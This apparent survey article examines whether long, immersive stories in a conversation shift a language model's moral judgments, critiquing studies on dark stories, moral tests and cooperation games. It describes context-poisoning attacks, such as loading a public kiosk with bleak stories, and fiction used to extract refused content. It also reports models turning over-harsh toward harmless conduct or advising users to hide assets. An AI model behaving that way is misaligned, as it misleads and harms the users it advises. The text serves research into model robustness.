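# Immersive stories and the stability of a language model's values within a conversation

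## What it means for a story to change a model's values

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, calculating which piece is likely to follow the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful default character, the Assistant persona, which researchers can also locate in the model's internal activity. The further training leaves the model with fairly regular tendencies in its moral judgments, priorities and actions. People call these tendencies its values, a term used here without claiming that the model has an inner moral life.

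A model often has to act on those tendencies in conversations that contain stories. A user may write a novel with the model over an afternoon, ask it to speak as a murderer, or describe a frightening scene as though both of them were in it. Researchers want to know whether such material changes a model's moral answers. They focus on the text's immersion, meaning how long, vivid, emotional and first-person it is, and how far the model takes part in it. A text can be highly immersive in this sense whether or not a language model feels anything.

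People commonly use language models for fiction. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of two free ChatGPT-based chatbots agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. An automatic classifier marked 195,271 of them (34%) as requests for fiction, broadly defined to include role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 conversations. One user returned to the same time-travel romance about a news editor in more than 30 conversations.

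The 34% figure overstates how widespread the habit is. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the 34% fell to 7.1%. The chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with machine learning, and required no account, so their users were not representative of the public. The count also covers only requests for fiction, not how often someone turns from a story to a real decision in the same conversation, which is the case that matters most here.

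### Why the same question gets a different answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. The conversation changes the context, which is all the text the model can see when it answers, including the developer's instructions, earlier turns, any pasted chapter and the question itself. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software randomly picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. An answer is therefore a sample from a distribution, p(answer | question, context), where the vertical bar means "given".

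Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, turn this into a definition of change. Write x for the question, y for the answer, c for the text that has accumulated and ∅ for an empty context. A shift is the move

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

and the same expression with an action a in place of y covers what a model does when it can use tools such as an email account. Here c is a story.

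Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, whether a man should wreck the car of a partner who cheated him, and it approves twice. After a revenge novel, it approves seventeen times in a hundred, a shift of 15 percentage points. A single approving answer after the novel would prove little, since the model occasionally approves without it. An average over many questions can also mislead, because opposite shifts cancel out. If a story raises approval by ten points on half the questions and lowers it by ten on the other half, the net change is zero, but the average magnitude is ten points. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a study that placed short emotional anecdotes before moral questions, reports both figures. It uses the magnitude to test whether judgments move at all and the net change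 to test whether they move in a predictable direction.

The story doesn't change the model's weights, so the shift lasts only while the story is in the context. In a new conversation the distribution is p(y | x, ∅) again, so the Lexington writer reset the model with each new chat. However, some applications save notes between sessions and put them back into the context, which can bring back part of the story. Telling a model that the story is over also leaves the story in the context, so the model still conditions its next answer on every chapter.

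A chapter about revenge can affect how a model answers a later question about a real colleague. The first stage of training rewards a model for using earlier text to predict later text, and in human writing the two usually agree in mood and outlook. A narrator who is bitter on page one will probably still be bitter on page ninety. Later training instead pulls the model towards the Assistant persona's usual reply. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, use the term context adherence for the tendency to stay coherent with the story, role and emotional tone already given. They suggest that it does in a model roughly what absorption does in a reader. This is plausible, but so far context adherence is more a description of the pattern than an explanation of it.

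### Four changes after a revenge novel

A user and a model might write thirty chapters about Mara, whose business partner forged her signature and took her company. In the story, she sets out to ruin him. The user then mentions a real colleague who took credit for the user's work, and asks whether to get back at him. In a new conversation, the model would advise collecting evidence and going to a manager.

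After the novel, the model might give the same advice in Mara's short, cold sentences. This is a tone shift, a change in mood, vocabulary or voice that leaves the recommendation the same. A usually cheerful model that turns grim looks alarming in a transcript, and anyone who judges by tone will count too many of these shifts as changes in values.

In chapter thirty-one, Mara may declare that mercy is for people who can afford it. The model writes such a line inside a frame, a pretence in which neither party takes a statement as the speaker's own. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know is not a direct expression of the speaker's views,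 and the document's honesty rules do not apply to it. The document also bars businesses that build on Claude from instructing it to abandon its core principles while it plays a role, so Anthropic expects the voice to change and the principles to remain. In the notation used here, "What would Mara do?" and "What should I do?" are different questions x, so giving them different answers does not count as a shift.

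A value shift is a change in what the model judges right, prioritises or chooses, compared with its answer to the same question without the story. To test for one, the user first has to end the fiction with an exit probe, such as "The novel is finished. Answer as yourself: should I get back at my colleague?" If approval of retaliation has risen from 2 in 100 to 17 in 100, the story has changed the model's judgment, or something that came with the story has, such as its length, which a proper experiment must rule out. A shift may not be obvious from the wording. Yu and colleagues describe an AI campus counsellor that normally tells a bullied student to turn to trusted people. After many stories of betrayal and abandonment, it suggests that the student might be safer not expecting help. The second reply gives different advice, even though it breaks no safety rule and contains nothing violent.

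The remaining change is in conduct. A model given the user's email account and asked to deal with the colleague might call retaliation wrong and then copy the colleague's clients into an accusing message, or it might talk like Mara and send a courteous note to the personnel department. What a model states is an imperfect guide to what it does. Geng and colleagues measured both, in experiments with debate rather than fiction. After arguing with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet (54.7% of cases against 24.9%), but the two changed their behaviour about equally often (40.6% and 40.0%).

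Fiction can also disguise a request for content that a model would refuse if asked plainly, which Anthropic describes as treating creative work "as a shield". A model that complies may have the same values as before. It may have misread the purpose of the request or given the creative purpose too much weight against the risk, much as a pharmacist can fill a forged prescription without changing her views on addiction. Evidence of changed values would have to come from elsewhere, such as a different answer to an exit probe about whether such content does harm. A model's values could also change without such compliance. After thirty chapters with Mara, it could refuse every forbidden request and still have become more willing to recommend revenge.

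### What stories do to human readers

The expectation that a story might shift a model's judgments comes from research on people. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined narrative transportation as absorption into a story, with attention, mental imagery and feeling all focused on its events. Following the psychologist Richard Gerrig, they compared the reader to a traveller who loses touch with some facts of the real world and returns somewhat changed. People weighing an argument draw on their own knowledge and look for flaws, but Green and Brock proposed that transported readers do this less and so think of fewer objections. They also proposed that the events feel more like the reader's own experience, and that attachment to a character makes the character's beliefs more persuasive.

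Green and Brock wrote a 15-item questionnaire to measure how absorbed readers were in a story, with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." They then ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. The first three used a true account of a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Readers with higher absorption scores held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its protagonists, and in the second experiment they found fewer false notes in the text. These correlations don't show that absorption changed beliefs, since people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock used reading instructions to lower absorption, and story-consistent beliefs fell too, which suggests that absorption does affect beliefs. Labelling a story as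 fact or fiction generally made no difference, which is a reason to doubt that a fictional frame limits a story's influence.

Later pooled estimates are modest. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) found that exposure to a narrative correlated with matching beliefs at r = .17, attitudes at .19, intentions at .17 and behaviour at .23, though the behaviour estimate came from only five studies. With groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people who were exposed to the story and people who were not. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects for film, television and radio, from 0.21 standard deviations for behaviour to 0.32 for beliefs, and the effects were still present weeks later. Print, the closest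 medium to what a model receives, had weaker effects in at least one field. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found an overall correlation of only .063, with no significant effect for printed stories.

Whether a story persuades through its form or its message is still unclear. The meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues included 14 comparisons between a narrative and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The narratives did somewhat better on average, but the difference was never significant, and 14 comparisons are few. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had a stronger effect on intentions. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a model reads a story and then answers differently, because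 a plain statement of the same content might have changed its answers as much.

Readers also resist some of the moral views in stories. David Hume observed in 1757 that readers adjust fairly easily to princesses who fetch water from the spring, but balk when a poem describes vicious conduct without any sign of blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* recounts. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance. In a standard example from Kendall Walton, a story's narrator states that Giselda did right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers who accept talking mice and flying cars in a story do not accept this. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls their response a doubling of the narrator, in which they stop taking the sentence as true in the story and take it as the narrator's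 opinion.

Hume's sentence contains both of the explanations that philosophers have argued over since. Some say that readers cannot imagine the Giselda verdict, because wrongness depends on lower-level facts, such as the deliberate killing of a child, and the story leaves those facts unchanged. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argues that readers are mainly unwilling to imagine it. People routinely export things from realistic fiction into their picture of the world, such as a medical fact from a hospital novel, and she thinks they decline to imagine the verdict because they sense that they are being asked to export it too. A third camp denies that there is a special phenomenon to explain, since reactions vary so much with the reader and the details in the story.

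Language models show something that resembles resistance. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters, from saints to villains, and scored their faithfulness to each character by starting from 5 and deducting for lapses. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but decent characters and merely selfish ones, and the models often played cunning characters as crudely aggressive. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages the deceit that a villain needs. That is a reasonable guess, but other language models did the scoring, and low fidelity could have other causes, such as a shortage of well-written schemers in the training text.

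*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes an older, looser parallel. In it, models wrote stories that were supposed to treat a given statement, such as a conspiracy theory, as true. One small model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, mostly wrote worlds in which the statement was false and one person believed it. This resembles the doubled narrator, but the awkward premises were mostly about matters of fact, and human readers seldom object to those.

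Only part of the human research transfers to a model. The parts about the text do, since an experimenter can make a story longer, more vivid or first-person and record whether the model's answers change. Before-and-after comparisons also transfer, and they work better than with people because a model can repeatedly answer the same question without the story in its context, while a person can't unread it. The idea that readers' objections fade can still be tested as a claim about output, by counting the counterarguments the model raises with and without the story.

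The experience of being transported by a story does not carry over from human readers to models. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define transportation as an experiential state, and researchers typically measure it by asking readers about it. A model can fill in the questionnaire, but its ratings are also samples from p(y | x, c), and after thirty vivid chapters a high rating for vivid imagery is a likely continuation whether or not there was any imagery. An item about noticing activity in the room has no meaning for a model. A story's effect on a model also ends with the context, whereas a film's effects on people can last for weeks. We can't simply assume that a model has the motive Gendler describes, the wish to keep a bad idea out of one's outlook. The safest counterpart is a trained tendency that makes certain sentences less probable.

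### When a changed answer is the right answer

In the debate over Giselda, the philosopher Kathleen Stock asks readers to imagine a town where every girl who lives faces unspeakable slavery. This makes the verdict on the killing at least comprehensible. A reader who softens in response has applied the same principles to new facts. Models need to be able to do the same. If the user mentions between chapters that the colleague has threatened to come to the house tonight, a model that still advised collecting evidence and seeing a manager would be failing the user.

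A change in a model's values is legitimate updating if a relevant fact or argument justifies it, and distortion if it comes from features with no bearing on the question, such as the mood of the prose or how often a grievance recurs. Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude's influence on people. Claude may use evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Emotional appeals can therefore cause either kind of change, depending on whether they fit the facts. Invented events are not evidence about the world, so a bribe taken by Mara's manager is not evidence about the user's manager. But an argument that Mara makes about bribery is as good or bad as it would be in an essay.

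Shaw and colleagues used short first-person texts, on subjects such as a picnic or a foul smell, that human raters had scored for pleasantness. They excluded extreme ones, such as those about the death of a relative, because a bereavement could plausibly excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also excluded anecdotes that taught a moral lesson, and in one test they set the moral scenario "later" than the anecdote. Judgments still changed, and in the worst case, unpleasant anecdotes cut a small Llama model's probability of choosing the clearly moral action by about 30 percentage points compared with no added text. Compared with neutral anecdotes, the largest drop in the same test was about 9 points, so much of the effect may come from having any anecdote at all.

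*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same principle, that a competent respondent should find the same morally relevant features in a case even when irrelevant details or a chat history surround it. Its results are more encouraging. The two results are compatible because a model can list the right considerations every time and still weigh them differently after an unpleasant anecdote.

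An answer that stays the same also needs scrutiny. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to disagreement, found that more capable models mostly kept their position when they had a single ally and gave way mainly when opposition was unanimous. It points out that this resistance is not justified in itself, because a claim far from the model's position may be correct, and that evidence should determine whether the model changes its mind. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a related concern, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A model that keeps saying "retaliation is wrong" might then be repeating a stock phrase that it would abandon if the prompt were worded differently.

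For the revenge novel, we can in principle separate the two kinds of change by writing out everything in the conversation that truly bears on the user's colleague as a few plain sentences, r, and comparing p(y | x, r) with p(y | x, c). If r alone raises approval of retaliation from 2 in 100 to 17, the conversation supplied information or an argument, and we can ask whether it was good. If approval stays at 2 with r, the fifteen-point rise in the full conversation came from the way the story was told or from its length.

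## Dark stories read before a moral test

Yu and colleagues, who described the campus counsellor that stopped telling a bullied student to seek help, ran the experiment closest to the revenge novel. In a procedure they call BreakingBad, they gave models dark stories followed by a standard multiple-choice test of moral judgment, and compared the scores with the same models' scores without the stories. Most research on making models misbehave relies on harmful requests, open or disguised. These stories contain no requests to the model, so a filter for harmful requests would find nothing to block.

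The collection has 300 stories. A hundred are first-person accounts of extreme violence, which Yu and colleagues adapted from real homicide cases. The other 200 are about everyday wrongs, with 50 each on mistreatment of vulnerable people, invasion of privacy, violence and injury, and deception.

Yu and colleagues list ten models. Four are closed: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and one listed only as "Anthropic Claude". The other six have downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-Nemotron, Llama-3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and Mistral-7B. These six range from 7 billion to 671 billion weights.

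Each model gave its most probable answer, without the random sampling normally used to produce a reply. This makes a run repeatable, but the score doesn't show how far the probabilities moved. A story can cut the probability of the right answer from 90% to 55% without changing the score. If two answers were nearly tied before the story, a tiny change can lower the score by a full mark.

### What the test asks

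The test, Moral Scenarios, is one of 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam for language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam and found that early models did especially badly on this subject. Each question presents two short first-person scenarios, and the model must pick which of them, if any, show the narrator doing something clearly wrong by ordinary US moral standards as of 2020. The four answer options cover every combination of verdicts, so a model that guesses will be right 25% of the time. In the example used in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other, and the correct answer is that only the suburban driving is wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page, *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, covers 77 older open models, of which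 only 17 scored above 30% on the full set of 895 questions.

The scenarios come from ETHICS, an earlier collection that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues describe in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas. For the short everyday scenarios, paid writers composed one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not clearly wrong. Other workers then labelled the scenarios again, and the team threw out those that produced much disagreement. The team also steered writers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing. Yu and colleagues describe the test as a measure of judgment in complex situations, such as whether someone may break a rule for the greater good in an emergency, but the ETHICS team tried to leave out questions of that kind.

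The questions are also about ordinary American standards, which aren't necessarily the model's own. An anthropologist can report a community's morals accurately without sharing them, and in principle a model could do the same. A lower score therefore directly shows only that the model has become worse at stating what most people think. The model's recommendations may also have changed, but the test doesn't measure them.

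The format adds a difficulty that has little to do with morals, because the model has to judge two scenarios and then find the letter that matches both verdicts. Older models do much better when they judge one scenario at a time, mainly because the answer format is simpler. If a model judges both scenarios equally well and its errors are independent, a score of 60% on the pairs corresponds to about 77% on single scenarios.

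### How far the scores fell

Yu and colleagues report exact scores for two models before and after the homicide stories. The other columns are calculated from those scores, and the last one includes only the part of each score above 25%, the score expected from guessing.

| Model | Without stories | After homicide stories | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the original score | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
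|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.0% | 49.2% | 10.8 | 18% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7% | 38.7% | 14.0 | 27% | 51% |

If GPT-4.1-mini answered all 895 questions, its correct answers fell from 537 to 440. That net loss of 97 is too large to be explained by chance in which questions the test included. Mistral-7B lost about half of its advantage over random guessing.

Yu and colleagues' main result is an average fall in scores of 12% to 31%. They don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original score, but a share fits better. Measured as shares, the drops for both models in the table are within the range. Measured in points, the drop for GPT-4.1-mini would be below it, although they present that model as a clear example of the effect. Neither reading can describe all ten models, because Nemotron's score hardly changed and a few models improved slightly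 in some conditions.

The everyday stories also lowered scores, so the effect did not depend on reading about murder. Stories about violence and privacy lowered scores the most on average. GPT-4.1-mini was particularly sensitive to the violent stories, while Mistral-7B lost accuracy after almost every kind of story.

Yu and colleagues dismiss the occasional improvements as unstable answers that happened to be right. That may well be true, but some of the declines could have the same cause. Counting improvements as interference and declines as moral degradation makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. A fairer account would report, for every model, how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

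### Harsher verdicts and looser ones

A fall in accuracy may not mean a decline in morals, although the study's title, *Bad company corrupts good morals*, encourages that reading. On the racetrack question, a model that has become more lenient might judge both speeding in the suburbs and racing on a track acceptable, while one that has become more severe might judge both wrong. Either model loses one mark, so the score doesn't show which change occurred.

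Yu and colleagues found that after the stories, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 and a model called Qwen-32B increasingly condemned harmless everyday behaviour. They describe these models as over-defensive. The GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 began to tolerate minor wrongs that they had previously rejected, which Yu and colleagues call moral desensitisation. Nemotron, Qwen-14B and Claude Sonnet 4 became stricter on some questions and more lenient on others.

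Mistral-7B had the larger of the two drops in the table, and by this account its errors came from judging too harshly. That makes it hard to describe the drop as corruption by the dark stories. Excessive harshness is still a failure, since a counsellor that treats ordinary conduct as wrongdoing can do damage. But it needs a different remedy than excessive leniency does, and more safety training might make it worse.

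A model's score can also stay stable while its answers change. Nemotron's accuracy barely changed, but its answers apparently moved in both directions and roughly cancelled out. A model that stops telling the two scenarios apart and gives the same letter every time will score near 25%. Yu and colleagues report that the weakest models tended to fall into mechanical answers of this sort. "Reasoning breaks down" describes those models better than a change of values does.

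They do not publish the counts behind these patterns. Knowing how many harmless acts each model newly condemned, and how many wrong acts it newly excused, would answer most of the question.

The direction of the effect may also depend on whether a model is choosing its own action or judging someone else's. Shaw and colleagues put short emotional anecdotes before moral questions. Unpleasant anecdotes generally made models more likely to choose a rule-breaking action when the choice was theirs, and more likely to disapprove of other people's behaviour. Disapproval changed most in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, whose average probability of answering "It's wrong" about everyday situations was 48 percentage points higher than with no anecdote. Moral Scenarios tests only judgments of other people's behaviour, so a model could judge more harshly on it while also giving more ruthless advice.

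### The missing neutral story

Yu and colleagues compared dark stories with no story, but not with a neutral story of the same length, so the falls could come from the darkness, the story form, or the amount of text before the question. They don't report how long the stories were or how many a model read before each question, so the effect of length is hard to estimate.

Length can have a large effect on models of this size. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took questions from across MMLU and inserted essays by the programmer Paul Graham between each problem and its answer options. Mistral-7B scored 54.1% without the essays, 13.9 points less with 7,500 tokens of them, and 20.3 points less with 30,000. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, about three quarters of an English word. At 7,500 tokens, the model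 could still repeat the problem word for word as often as before. That amount of text, with no murders in it, lowered Mistral-7B's score by almost exactly as much as the homicide stories did.

The match is suggestive, but splitting a question in half with essays, as one experiment did, is probably more disruptive than putting a story in front of it. When Du and colleagues put blank space before an intact question, Mistral-7B lost only 5.5 points at 7,500 tokens and 10.1 at 30,000. Larger commercial models mostly lost less. GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 2.1 points on MMLU with blank space in the middle of the question. This makes length a weaker explanation for GPT-4.1-mini's fall of 10.8, although the smaller model may be less robust.

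Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, doubts that length by itself does much harm. On a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4,096 tokens of readable neutral text lowered MMLU accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%. The same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Blank space is therefore a poor test of length, because it is a strange input that does harm of its own. Liu recommends that any claim about length include a control with readable neutral text in the same position. Claims about stories need the same control, because length could account for all of Mistral-7B's fall on Du and colleagues' figures but might account for very little of it on Liu's.

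Such a control could strengthen the result. Shaw and colleagues' neutral anecdotes accounted for much of the change in the Llama model's choices. For Gemma's verdicts on other people, however, the effect was slightly larger when measured against the neutral anecdotes, rising from 48 points to 53, so the unpleasantness of the text clearly mattered. Either could be true of Yu and colleagues' stories. Their main comparison supports the claim that putting these texts before the test lowers some models' scores, but it doesn't show whether a dull text would have done the same.

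### Which questions, and which stories

Two further comparisons in the study are more informative, because they set one story against another instead of against nothing.

Yu and colleagues sorted the test questions into five categories: ambiguous morality, vulnerable people, privacy, violence and injury, and deception. After the models read the stories, errors increased most on morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people. Accuracy fell less on questions about explicit physical harm or plain dishonesty. When the team replaced the general homicide stories with stories about the neglect or abuse of vulnerable people, several models lost considerably more accuracy on questions about vulnerable people.

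This result is some evidence that a story's content matters, since length alone should have the same effect whatever the subject. However, Yu and colleagues do not report matching the two sets of stories for length. Content could have this effect without anything like immersion. Liu tested whether models could find a stated fact in a long text. Neutral text did little harm to most of the small models, and most of the decline in performance came from statements that gave a competing answer to the same question. A story in which someone neglects an elderly relative and presents this as normal could similarly act as a competing answer to a question about neglect. If so, a few flat sentences with the same message might have as much effect as a vivid story.

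The category called ambiguous morality is puzzling because the test excluded ambiguous dilemmas. It probably contains questions in which a small detail decides the verdict, such as where the fast driving takes place. Verdicts on these questions are plausibly the easiest to change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which applied 11 kinds of edit to 2,939 scenarios, found that verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time, while verdicts that blamed the other person flipped only 8.9% of the time. However, Yu and colleagues don't give the size of their categories, and a category can gain more errors simply because it has more questions. It is also unclear how they classified a question whose two scenarios belong to different categories.

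Yu and colleagues also compared narrators by telling the same events in the first person ("I committed...") and in the third. First-person versions lowered accuracy more across several models, by up to 18%. This is the study's best-controlled result, since both versions contain the same events and should be about equally long. It is also the most directly relevant to immersion.

The 18% is a maximum from "some settings", not an average, and it seems to be the relative increase in the fall. If so, a 10-point fall would become an 11.8-point fall, a difference of about 16 questions out of 895. An effect that small should be reported with an estimate of its uncertainty, but Yu and colleagues give none.

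A simpler explanation than immersion could also be that the model confuses who is speaking. Every scenario in the test has a narrator who uses "I". After a first-person confession of murder, a model might take the "I" who drives very fast in a test scenario to be the murderer, which would give it reason to suspect even an innocent act. A third-person story leaves much less room for this confusion. Giving the murderer a name and rewriting the test questions to be about someone else would show whether the first-person effect survives.

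*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* provides independent evidence that point of view matters. Changing the point of view of the dilemma itself flipped 24.3% of verdicts, against a noise floor of 8.3%. Yu and colleagues changed only the text before the question, which makes any effect they found more surprising.

### Advice after dark stories

Yu and colleagues next looked at advice, which is closer to what a user would see. They bought a commercial "digital human" for about $245, which is software that gives a language model an animated face and a voice for uses such as public information kiosks. They then gave a model the same request with and without dark stories before it, in four settings: psychological counselling, education, medical assistance, and financial and legal advice.

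The clearest pair of replies is about divorce. Without stories, the model advises that spouses should generally divide marital property fairly and follow legal procedures. After stories about hidden assets and courts that failed the victims, it replies that "Fair division exists mostly on paper" and suggests using trusts and changes in company ownership to shield assets before negotiations. The recommended action changes as well as the tone. In the education pair, a student asks about scholarships. Without stories, the model discusses grades and extracurricular activities. After stories of favouritism, it replies that hidden networks and political self-protection often matter more.

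Yu and colleagues report that in the medical setting, after reading stories about overwhelmed hospitals, several models offered patients less reassurance and treated neglect as an unavoidable result of scarce resources. They do not print a pair of replies showing this change.

The paper gives no rates for any of the four settings. We don't know how many conversations the researchers held, how often the advice changed, or which models wrote the replies they chose to print. The examples show that a model can give such advice after dark stories, but not how often it will. We also can't tell whether a second attempt without stories would occasionally have produced equally cynical advice.

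Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the request identical isolates the effect of the stories. That effect includes the influence of any information the stories contain. If the student had been describing corruption at their own university, a warning about favouritism would be a legitimate response to that information, but it would not be if the stories were fiction or were about other people.

Yu and colleagues worry that someone could fill a public kiosk's context with bleak stories during a long conversation and then leave, so that the next visitor gets advice from the altered counsellor. The attack works only if the kiosk carries text over from one visitor to the next, so starting a new conversation for each person would prevent it. Yu and colleagues mention resetting the context as one of several possible defences, but report no tests of them.

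They also report that the animated character made the replies darker than plain text did. Again they give no numbers, and the cause is unclear. A face and voice that the software adds to a finished reply can't influence that reply. The platform may have supplied extra instructions or kept more of the earlier conversation, in which case the darker replies would be due to differences in the text the model received.

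Finally, Yu and colleagues gave the models personality probes based on psychiatric descriptions of antisocial personality and on the PID-5, a questionnaire about harmful personality traits. After long exposure to first-person stories, the models' answers showed more cynicism, hostility, manipulativeness and emotional detachment, and less empathy. The paper presents these results in profile charts and does not give the numbers in the text. Yu and colleagues say they are not attributing a human personality to the models.

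A model that still has a hostile narrator's story in its context may simply be answering the questionnaire in the narrator's voice. An exit probe would have helped rule this out, but Yu and colleagues do not report using one. They note that such changes often appeared in models that still answered the moral test correctly. This could mean that the test misses something important, or that the stories mostly changed the models' tone.

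### Alignment levels and the choice of models

Yu and colleagues conclude that moderately aligned models are the most vulnerable. They sorted models into high, medium and low alignment by their scores on Moral Scenarios without stories. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "aligned", which is that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They also used the same test to measure how much damage the stories did.

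This creates two problems. Models that start close to 25% have little room to fall, so the middle group can easily show larger losses than the bottom one regardless of its values. A high score on a multiple-choice exam also partly reflects general ability, including the ability to ignore irrelevant text, so the finding may only mean that models that do better on tests are harder to distract. The labels are inconsistent too. Yu and colleagues introduce GPT-4.1-mini as an example of a more strictly aligned system but later use it as their main example of a moderately aligned one. The experiment does show that models differ a good deal in how much the stories affect them, but it doesn't connect those differences to how their developers trained them.

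The models in the paper's account of failure patterns also don't fully match the ten in its description of the experiment. Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B appear in the account, but no entry on the list could stand for them. Claude Sonnet 4 may be the entry "Anthropic Claude", which gives no version. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral and Yi-34B are on the list but not in the account of failure patterns. These may be clerical errors, but they leave it unclear which models the general statements cover. Each of the three patterns also rests on only a few models.

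Half of the ten models on Yu and colleagues' list date from 2023 or early 2024, including Mistral-7B, which had the most dramatic result, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Shaw and colleagues consistently found smaller effects for GPT-4.1 than for the small open models they tested, so results from a 7-billion-weight model probably overstate the effect on a leading one. But they found only a weak relation between size and sensitivity, and some larger models were more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion weights, is by far the largest model on Yu and colleagues' list whose size is public, and it is among those they say became more tolerant of minor wrongs.

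## Stories about cooperation read before a shared-pot game

*The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benign stories about teamwork would make copies of a language model more generous to one another. The study started from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that shared stories let humans cooperate in very large numbers. It measured what models chose when they had something of their own to give up, whereas in the test that followed the dark stories, models only judged other people's conduct.

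### The game

The copies, called agents, play a public goods game, which economists use to study conflicts between private and common interest. In each round, N agents receive T tokens each. An agent puts t of them into a shared pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all the agents, including any who gave nothing. An agent therefore ends the round with

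π = T − t + (m × total contributions) / N

In the main experiment, N = 4, T = 10 and m = 1.5. If all four agents give everything, the pot grows from 40 to 60 and each ends with 15. If nobody gives anything, each ends with 10. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 45 and pays everyone 11.25. The free-rider, who kept 10 tokens, ends with 21.25. Each token in the pot returns only 0.375 of a token to its giver, so in a single round an agent always earns the most by giving nothing.

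Four agents play for five rounds. They can't talk, but after each round they learn the group's total and their own payoff, so they can respond to others' generosity by giving more. An agent may therefore give in an early round out of self-interest. The last round is the only one in which a selfish agent clearly has no reason to give. The outcome measure, the collaboration score, is the share of the 200 available tokens that the agents put into the pot, whatever their motive.

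### Eight tales and four baselines

Großmann and colleagues played 100 games with each of twelve prompts. Every agent ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Eight prompts contained summaries of cooperation-themed tales, averaging about 262 tokens. The four baselines were no added text, an instruction to maximise the agent's own reward, and two invented nonsense stories. The lengths and themes in the table come from a later conference version, in which one tale, Spoons, is much longer than the rest.

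| Text | Theme | Length in tokens | Score, same text for all four (± standard deviation) | Score with a permanent free-rider | Payoff in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old man and sons | Strength through family unity | 220 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.61 | 63.6 |
| Turnip | Every contribution matters | 324 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.66 | 65.2 |
| Spoons | Mutual aid through sharing | 867 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.72 | 64.4 |
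| Teamwork | Combining strengths | 309 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.55 | 67.1 |
| Musketeers | Strategic alliance | 273 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.58 | 65.5 |
| Peacemaker | Dialogue and consensus | 256 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.58 | 66.3 |
| Soup | Pooling resources, generosity | 285 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.60 | 68.2 |
| Odyssey | Resilience, wisdom, alliances | 322 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.55 | 68.2 |
| Nonsense: plumber | Creative problem solving | 305 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.60 | 68.4 |
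| Nonsense: carrot | Curiosity and self-reward | 320 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.60 | 70.7 |
| No added text | None | 0 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.49 | 73.8 |
| "Maximise your reward" instruction | None | 10 | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 0.50 | 90.9 |

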